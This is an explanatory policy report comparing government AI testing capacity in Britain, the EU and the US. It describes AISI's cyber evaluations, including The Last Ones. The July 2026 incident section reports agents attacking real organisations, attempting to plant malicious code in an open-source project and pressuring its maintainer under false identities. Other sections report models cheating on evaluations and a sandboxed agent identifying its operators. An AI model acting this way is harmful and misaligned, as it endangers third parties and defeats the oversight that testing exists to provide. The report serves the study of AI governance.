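# Government technical expertise in AI and the choice of a direct state role in frontier development

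## Why a government needs its own AI experts, and what it may have to decide

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models. The general skills that let a model write software or read scientific papers can also help with network attacks, weapons design or code-breaking. These are national-security-relevant capabilities, meaning abilities that a state treats as a security matter. Governments therefore have to judge how dangerous and how useful each new generation of models is. They also have to decide whether to leave development to the companies under general rules or to take a direct role, meaning any arrangement in which the state helps decide what a company builds or releases, or owns or runs part of the work.

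The companies hold most of the knowledge needed for that judgement. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, contrasts AI with nuclear technology and the early internet. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet grew out of work at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In AI, private firms own almost 94 percent of the computing power in the United States.

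A company about to sell a model has an interest in judging it favorably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent private auditors, warns against relying on companies “grading their own homework,” a practice with a poor record in many industries. Even an honest firm has a competitive reason to keep its findings secret, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote in May 2026 that briefings to US policymakers were infrequent and tended to be “high-level and sanitized.” Egan and colleagues point out that companies also lack both national security expertise and a commercial incentive to manage national security risks. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) contrasts the AI industry, which largely polices itself, with the car industry, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and uses it to set standards.

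The dependence extends to policy. On June 2, 2026, a day after the White House issued an executive order on frontier AI, OpenAI published a full blueprint for federal regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology observed in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that a developer had offered a framework while Washington was still searching for one. The blueprint asked for a stronger government testing center, so OpenAI was not asking to go unregulated. But a government without its own specialists would struggle to tell which parts of such a proposal serve the public and which serve the company.

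The usual remedy is testing. In an evaluation, testers give a model tasks, such as finding a flaw in software, and record how often and how well it succeeds. A pre-deployment evaluation is done before public release. Testers sometimes switch off the model's safeguards (the measures that make it refuse dangerous requests) to find out what it can do, including tasks it would otherwise refuse. A government has technical expertise when its own staff can design, run and interpret such tests, not just read the developers' reports.

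*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies Collins and Evans's distinction between two kinds of expertise to AI. Interactional expertise lets a regulator talk credibly with developers, and contributory expertise is needed to build the systems. AI governance relies on interactional expertise, and the paper argues that this starts to be insufficient as models become able to game evaluations and hide what they can do.

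### Four questions

Before a government chooses a role, it needs to know what a model can do, how soon others will have the same ability, whether safeguards and security will hold, and whether the state would do better than the company. No single kind of expert can answer all four questions.

Evaluators have to experiment to find out what a model can do, and a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks, gives only part of the answer. Performance depends on scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps, so evaluators have to try many setups to find the model's highest ability. The Institute for Progress adds that they must read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it reached a solution by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Tests related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons also require expertise in those subjects,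 which bodies such as the Department of Energy have.

They also need access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that regulators cannot independently find out about models that companies use only in-house, and that they lack authority to demand the facts that would show the law covers such a model. But access is not enough. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) notes that expertise, computing power and infrastructure also matter a great deal but get less attention than access to models and data.

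Restricting one company delays a capability only until others can match it, so the value of a restriction depends on how soon they will. Estimating this takes intelligence work and forecasting. Analysts need to know what rivals are training and on which chips. They also need to estimate the open-weight lag, the time between a closed frontier model reaching a capability and a freely downloadable model matching it. These estimates are imprecise. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites figures showing that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low rate, a hundredfold fall takes a little over four years. At the high rate, it takes less than fourteen months, so a delay that makes good sense at the low rate may achieve almost nothing.

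Judging whether safeguards and security will hold requires knowing how attackers get around a model's refusals or steal its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that users could still obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The success rate of such attacks had fallen but remained relatively high. Developers varied widely in how much they disclosed about their safeguards, and there were no standardized outside audits of whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

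The state may know more than the company about theft and espionage, though. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president directed the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, to build partnerships with willing AI companies. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, these partnerships could include joint attack exercises and help with vetting personnel and hardening data centers.

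Whether the state would do better than the company is the hardest of the four questions to settle, because no test can answer it. Answering it takes knowledge of budgets, law and organizations as much as of AI. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that publicly owned models could follow democratic values instead of corporate profits. The doubts are about the state's competence, including its ability to hire. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers even median AI talent, and describes federal hiring as slow and bureaucratic. Lockwood, in a commentary on the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's proposal *The National Security Case for Public AI*, dismisses the idea that a public program could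 find “more affordable mission-driven staff” for this work.

These arguments are partly about different things. A state could have better motives than a company but worse engineers, and which matters more depends on the decision. Motives probably matter most in deciding whether to withhold a dangerous model, but building the next one requires good engineers.

### Seven steps of state involvement

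There are seven steps from the least direct state role to the most direct, and each lets a government do something it could not do at the previous one.

| Step | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Testing | Government staff measure a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. |
| Voluntary review | Developers hand over a model before release, while officials' objections can still change the outcome. |
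| Supervised self-policing | Outside auditors examine how a company runs its internal controls, and not only the models it submits. |
| Limits on a line of research | The government can slow or stop particular work before it yields a model or a published result. |
| Compulsion | The government can order a company to act, or to refrain, without its consent. |
| Part ownership | The state shares in the profits and, if its shares carry votes, takes part in decisions from inside. |
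| State-run project | The state directs a single frontier program and decides what it builds. |

Some people in the AI industry, as well as officials, want the government to take these steps. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to limit, or “pace,” the automation of AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress examined the letter the following month.

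Governments also do not always take these steps in order. In June 2026, the US government went from voluntary review to compulsion and back in about four weeks. According to a July account in Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, the White House set up a voluntary process in early June for developers to share models before release. Less than two weeks later, it banned access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, for fear of cyberattacks. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month.

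A more direct role does not always bring more control. A small stake without votes gives a government money but very little say. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, supports limited public stakes but warns that a state which owns part of an AI company may become less willing to investigate it. He also argues that nationalization usually begins gradually, through equity stakes, dependence on government contracts and national-security vetoes, rather than with a seizure. This process is close to what other writers call soft nationalization.

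### Too early and too late

Most early proposals for AI rules will inevitably rest on projections rather than robust evidence, as Egan and colleagues concede. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) add that premature rules can stifle innovation or lock in a poor design. A statutory definition may be obsolete before a legislature amends it.

Acting late creates a different problem, because a frontier model is much easier to run and copy than to train. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, Barnett writes, but the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. The weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government can find and watch a giant data center, but once the weights are public, it would have to watch every small cluster able to run them, and it could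 not recall the copies. Even if a model was never released, a state that deleted it could not prove to its rivals that no copy survived.

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI. He rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse, including the development and the release of catastrophically dangerous models, but he rates AI companies' influence over politics as reversible. These ratings are his judgements, and they concern governments that may one day want to stop frontier training altogether. Barnett accepts that much of the monitoring he describes is less useful to governments content with less assurance.

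Rapid AI progress shortens the time between when it is too early for a government to act and when it is too late. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August 2026, gives doubling times of seven months for AI capabilities in software development and five months in cybersecurity. If those rates held and a government took two years to hire and equip a testing team, models would be about 11 times as capable in software development and about 28 times as capable in cybersecurity when the team started work as when recruiting began.

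Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend quickly on institutions, channels of information and legal authority, leaving the larger decision for later. Taxpayers would bear nearly all of the cost, and developers very little. The case depends on assumptions that they state openly. The two most important are that AI could bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, and that competent institutions take years to build. A reader who rejects the first will see less reason to hurry. The second is harder to dispute, given government pay scales and hiring rules.

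### Three views of what expertise leads to

People who agree that governments need AI experts disagree about what should follow, or will follow, once they have them.

On one view, a government needs expertise before it takes a stronger role in AI. If it cannot judge a model, it should not order the model's withdrawal, buy a share in its maker or try to build its successor. Winter and Bullock come close to this view when they put capacity first and the decision second. It already looks doubtful as a description of how states behave. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that CAISI, the US government's testing center, seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June ban, and that its findings appear to have had little influence on the outcome. The ban's quick reversal may still support the view as advice, if the cases show that measures taken without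 expert judgement tend to go wrong.

Expertise could also substitute for a stronger state role. If good tests, clear standards and competent auditors protect the public well enough, the state does not need to command or own companies. AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game*, from a think tank that generally favors free markets, asks for a testing center with the staff, technical depth and authority to be a real partner in evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* would place much of the skill in private firms, so that the public need not depend on the government's competence. But test results are not binding, so this view holds only if companies change or hold back models because testers found something wrong, even without the threat of compulsion.

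A third possibility is that expertise leads to a stronger state role, whether or not anyone intends it. Officials who have seen a dangerous test result find it hard to do nothing, and the staff, secure facilities and access agreements used for testing would also be useful for control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that total state control in the United States or China depends on how the government perceives the risk and on leaps in AI development. Government testers help to form that perception. If expertise does lead to a stronger role, the states with the strongest testers will probably be the first to move beyond testing, and their officials will probably cite test results when they do. Britain does not fit this pattern well, because its AI Security Institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, by Transformer's count, but no direct regulatory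 powers.

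## Britain and the European Union: testing skill and legal power

Britain hired specialists without giving them authority over AI companies, while the European Union began by writing the law. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than a hundred technical staff, who test frontier models with the developers' permission. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, restrict the models' access to the European market and fine the companies. The unit in charge of evaluations had 36 people the week those powers took effect.

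### How Britain built AISI

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. As he recalls in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), they told him that AI's abilities were accelerating and that the pace surprised even them. That November he announced an AI Safety Institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments could make effective AI policy only if they understood the technology better than they did then. The institute's job was to supply policymakers with evidence and technical tools.

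By February 2024, about three months after its launch, AISI had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, taken on 23 new researchers and started testing models before their release, according to its dated index of its own work. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and, by its own count, more than 100 by mid-2026. Winter and Bullock's assumption that competent institutions take years to build holds only in part here, because AISI started testing within months but took much longer to reach its present size.

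In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said at the time that the institute's work would not change.

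AISI says it receives £66 million per financial year. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion and can award over £15 million in grants to outside researchers. The New York Times puts the government's total backing at £360 million and compares it with the roughly $10 million that CAISI will receive this year.

Many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some of them called a government “tour of duty.” Below the senior leadership, they can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), which is less than the top of the US federal pay scales. The institute can offer work on unreleased models, large computing resources and influence. An August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, promises “direct lines” to the prime minister's office. The chief technology officer, Jade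 Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser and used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. The chief scientist and the research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

Hiring from the industry brings in people who know how frontier models work but who also have ties to AI companies. Ian Hogarth, the investor who cofounded the institute and now chairs it, had been an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining, when the company was worth a small fraction of its current value.

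Under voluntary agreements, developers give AISI models before release and let it switch off some safety filters. It is less clear how much else they share. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while AISI claims “privileged access” to companies' development approaches. Both descriptions could be accurate if companies choose what to share. The institute has no regulatory power, so it cannot demand a model, delay a release or order a company to fix what its testers find.

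### One evaluation, step by step

AISI's test of network attacks, The Last Ones, requires several kinds of specialist. An AI agent (a model that uses tools and works on its own over many steps) must go from first reconnaissance to control of an entire simulated corporate network in 32 steps. AISI built the test because real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines, which short puzzles do not capture.

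Managers and policy staff first decide which model to test and agree terms with its developer. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models. If the terms give testers too little time, or don't let them remove the model's filters, they may miss a dangerous ability.

Domain experts then design the task. For a cyber test, these are people who know how intruders move through a network. They decide what counts as a step and how hard each one should be, and they estimate how long a human would take. AISI's 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is an estimate, not a timed result. The designers also decide how closely the simulation resembles a defended network, where staff may notice an intruder and respond. Tests in other subjects need different experts. The UK government's 2024 *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* lists researchers, engineers,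 and behavioral and social scientists for the work on AI's effects on society.

AISI has published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Machine-learning engineers connect the model being tested to its tools, run it, and choose how much computing each attempt may use. This limit is usually counted in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and even how fast the frontier appeared to move. The engineers' choice of limit can therefore change what ministers hear about the pace of AI.

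Before the first attempt, security staff have to build a sandbox, a computing environment that isolates the agent from everything outside the test. They should also watch the agent while it runs.

Measurement scientists decide how many attempts are enough and what conclusions the scores can support. On a 32-step attack, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 in the results first published, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

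The models have clearly advanced from no completions to several, but there were too few attempts to rank the models that finished reliably. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 3 successes in 10 attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. If the two Mythos versions were equally good, chance alone would still produce a gap at least as wide as 3 against 6 about one time in four. A minister who reads that the success rate has doubled needs an adviser who understands that the difference may be due to chance.

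AISI's 95 shorter cyber tasks pose a similar problem. In April, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported a 73 percent success rate for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks. The later comparison in Digital Watch lists Mythos Preview at 68.6 percent and GPT-5.5 at 71.4 percent. GPT-5.5 is ahead in that comparison, but Mythos Preview would be ahead if its April figure were used instead.

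Evaluators reading the transcripts can also find that a model got around the task. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its staff have built software to help them search the long transcripts and check their interpretations against the text. Policy staff and national security officials then turn the findings into advice, and the testers tell the developer what they found.

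This work has to start again whenever models outgrow a test. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated AISI's test environment, which means the tests could no longer measure how much better the next model was.

### The July 2026 runs

In July 2026, AISI compared a new simulated network with an existing one, testing seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the testers gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability.

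On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. The evaluation staff found that an agent had been acting against real people and organizations. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. In the following days they reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scanning and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

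The counts do not show how likely a model is to behave like this. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run. The other nine runs were Mythos 5's, about one in five of its 43 runs. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

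AISI had given the models internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was most surprised by that decision. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that the network was unrestricted and the filters were off. According to OpenAI, the task prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but it did not specify how they could use the open internet. In some runs the testers had also set up the prompt incorrectly, so the agent treated going beyond its limits as the only way to solve the task. AISI does not consider this a full explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

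Testing models safely takes skills that a good evaluation team may lack. AISI's evaluators knew how to draw out a model's highest ability, and they gave the agents more freedom for that purpose. Someone else needed to assess what a much stronger model would do with that freedom. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider. General security monitoring raised the alarm, because nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation itself.

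The institute had already had warnings. In April its own engineers had placed an agent in a sandbox, and despite their precautions the agent worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its operators. The finding about cheating came out on July 21, four days before the first unsanctioned action. AISI had people who understood the danger, but their knowledge had not yet changed how this test was set up.

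AISI has since promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. It also said it intended to have METR, an independent evaluation group, review the incident. These measures make testing less realistic, more expensive and slower, and a smaller testing body would find them harder to adopt. Outside testers can also put the models they test at risk. In a study covered in Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, researchers at RUSI, a British defense think tank, warn that the risks of giving evaluators access, including theft by state-backed hackers, remain poorly understood.

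In September AISI published a test of the same kind of behavior inside a simulation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Socket, which sells software security, notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings of this kind, although the technical document released with the model described them. OpenAI had already released Astra when AISI published its result, and AISI had no power to hold the model back.

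### What skill achieves without power

AISI has had most influence where others wanted its findings. Companies use them to repair their safeguards. The institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Its leader, Xander Davies, told The New York Times that companies try to fix such problems and report back. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The companies have their own safety teams, so AISI cannot claim all of that improvement, and its testers could still get past every system they tried.

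The government can also warn the public. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. That month, the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* used those findings to tell companies that AI's cyber abilities were growing faster than expected. A published British test also gives other governments an alternative to developers' claims and classified American assessments, which CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* says they do not want to rely on.

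AISI needs nobody's permission to test open-weight models. In July 2026 it found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. A government can keep measuring this lag even if every developer stops cooperating.

### Access that others can withdraw

Critics of voluntary testing argue that it lasts only as long as companies find it convenient, and could fail just when a model is most dangerous. Until the autumn of 2026, the evidence favored AISI's voluntary approach. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of only a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported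 that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August that no other country outside the United States could examine almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

Then Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to Politico reporting cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said Washington wanted to secure US systems first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

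AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, responded in a letter to a parliamentary committee. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers both the letter and the reported American request. De Zoete acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 but pointed out that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. He argued that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent capability jumps across the industry. On this view, the institute does not need every model, because seeing the first system to reach a new level lets it warn the government about all the others that will soon follow.

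That is a reasonable defense of AISI's usefulness as an early warning system, but a weaker defense of voluntary access, because someone outside the institute still decides which models it can examine. The argument would fail if a company withheld the first model to reach a new level.

On October 12 Narayan announced that the UK had gained access and that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* describes weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, including a royal gathering of AI companies in Scotland and meetings at the United Nations in New York. Narayan did not name all the models under test, and the reported White House request did not mention Google. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology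 has to be “clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome.”

The episode shows that Britain's testing arrangement depended on more than the companies' goodwill. OpenAI and Anthropic had cooperated with AISI for years and gained from its work, but their own government stepped in, and Britain had to repair the arrangement through diplomacy. A British law requiring companies to submit models for testing would have given Britain more power over a reluctant company. It would have helped less against the US government, which could have told an American company not to comply.

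Narayan has said that the British government would consider binding rules if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. That possibility may already encourage companies to cooperate, so AISI's record does not prove that voluntary testing works without a threat of compulsion. In October he announced plans to look at the reporting of serious AI incidents through a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told IT Pro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

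Members of Parliament need AISI's attention too, as ministers and developers do. In September Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, complained that its members had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for a reply. The reply then proposed a date when they were away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, wrote that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament. The institute keeps much of its research private, so members of Parliament have few ways to judge its work without such meetings.

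### The AI Office and its first requests

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the union's executive. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, makes the office responsible for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and include all frontier models. Developers must document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Those whose models pose "systemic risks," such as help with weapons or loss of human control, must also assess and reduce those risks.

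These duties began in 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, including before their release, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Officials can also interview company staff during an investigation, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

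The staff is small for that work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit on July 28. Three days later AP reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two figures may largely describe the same team, and AP did not say how many of the 38 were engineers rather than lawyers or administrators. Even if all 38 were engineers, AISI would have well over twice as many technical staff.

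The office has outside help. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a new scientific panel of 60 independent experts and names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A panel can advise on what to test and how to read the results, but it is less suited to building a simulated network and watching agents inside it for days.

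The office first used its powers in late August, when it sent companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks about compliance. The other asked about model security, independent outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models once they are on the market.

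According to Mätzler, the documents were titled “Simple request for information.” Mondaq explains that under the Act's rules for AI systems, nobody has to answer a simple request, although a misleading answer can bring a fine. For general-purpose models, according to Mondaq, Article 91 gives the Commission a stronger power to require documents that show compliance. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

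In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned two incidents from the summer, in which the companies' agents had broken into outside organizations during tests. The office sent them after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. Neither involved a product that a European customer was using, which probably makes them the hardest kind of case for a law built around the sale of models.

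### Where the contrast holds

The first requests show how an office with few specialists can use a legal power. A small office can ask 30 companies for a document that the law requires, and lawyers can see which ones failed to supply it. The office can also ask questions that AISI cannot compel companies to answer, including questions about training data. Companies have a reason to answer, even when the answer embarrasses them, because they have a duty to reply and could be fined.

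Judging an answer about safety is harder. Suppose a developer writes that outside evaluators found no dangerous cyber ability in its new model. To check the claim, officials would want to know how much computing power the evaluators allowed, whether the filters were off, how many attempts they made and whether anyone read the transcripts, and a unit that has run such tests will know to ask. If the office then decided to evaluate the model itself, it would need everything that The Last Ones needed, as well as a way to avoid the mistakes AISI made in its July runs, despite having more than a hundred technical staff and over two years of practice.

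AISI gives away its testing software and publishes many of its methods, so the AI Office will not have to build everything itself. But the AI Office still has to hire people who can use these tools and methods, and it competes for them with both AISI and the companies.

The EU's legal power also depends on the Commission's willingness to use it. In July, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to apply its new tools “with confidence and resolve.” Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizations behind the appeal, said in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. But after Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of “robbing” American companies and warned that it would pay “a very big price.”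 A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would carry the same risk, and the Commission would have to defend its technical case against companies that know far more about their own models than it does.

Both approaches may fail for some models. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organizations, and AISI confirmed in a letter quoted by ANI that nobody outside the United States had access when it was released. Britain's good relations had not secured it a copy. The EU can threaten to close its market only to a company that wants to sell there, and Anthropic was not offering the model in the EU.

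## The US testing center: staff, money and independence

Most frontier developers are American, so no foreign government can keep their models from Washington the way Washington reportedly kept some from Britain. But the US testing center, CAISI, has less money and fewer staff than Britain's AISI, and no more power to order companies to do anything. In 2026 it lost two directors and its freedom to publish.

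### From safety institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with it in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. NIST also formed a consortium of companies, universities and other organizations to advise on measuring AI safety, which grew from about 200 members to about 280. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments.

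In June 2025, four months after Britain renamed its own institute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus to national security risks and foreign AI. The next month, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which gave CAISI seventeen tasks, from building evaluations to comparing American models with foreign ones. The Institute for Progress points out that the plan only recommends these tasks and does not legally require any agency to carry them out. Congress has not written the center into law either, so an administration can change its mission or reduce its role without a vote.

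On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write “super intelligence,” or SI, in place of “artificial intelligence” wherever the law allows. The order's stated reason is that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence (text printed in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The change gave the center its latest name, and by the next day NIST's website called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

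The order has had little practical effect so far. The center has a new name but no new powers or money. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a legal summary, explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording and that the new term covers the same technology as the old one. The order also directs Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence, which could matter more if Congress adopted it.

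### What the agreements allow

On May 5, 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, describes testing models before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

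Developers frequently give the center versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also cover testing in classified environments. Some questions about weapons have classified answers, so officials can put them to a model only on a secure system.

The count of 40 evaluations doesn't show how thorough they were, since an evaluation can be a quick benchmark run or weeks of work by several specialists. CAISI has published assessments of Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, but has revealed little about its methods, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Transformer reviewed the technical documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none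 found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately or in classified form, but outsiders cannot check.

The companies take part voluntarily. White House officials had CAISI take down the announcement later in May while they finished the executive order on reviewing new models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

### Ten million dollars and a few dozen people

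Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer calculates a smaller gap, with AISI's funding almost six times CAISI's.

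A loan probably explains most of the difference between the two budget figures. CAISI also received $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. IFP includes this loan in its $15 million figure for the center's 2026 budget. The loan ran only to the end of fiscal 2026, so the lower budget figure, also $10 million, is a better guide to what the center can rely on. AISI's £66 million, about $89 million, is nearly nine times the lower figure and nearly six times IFP's.

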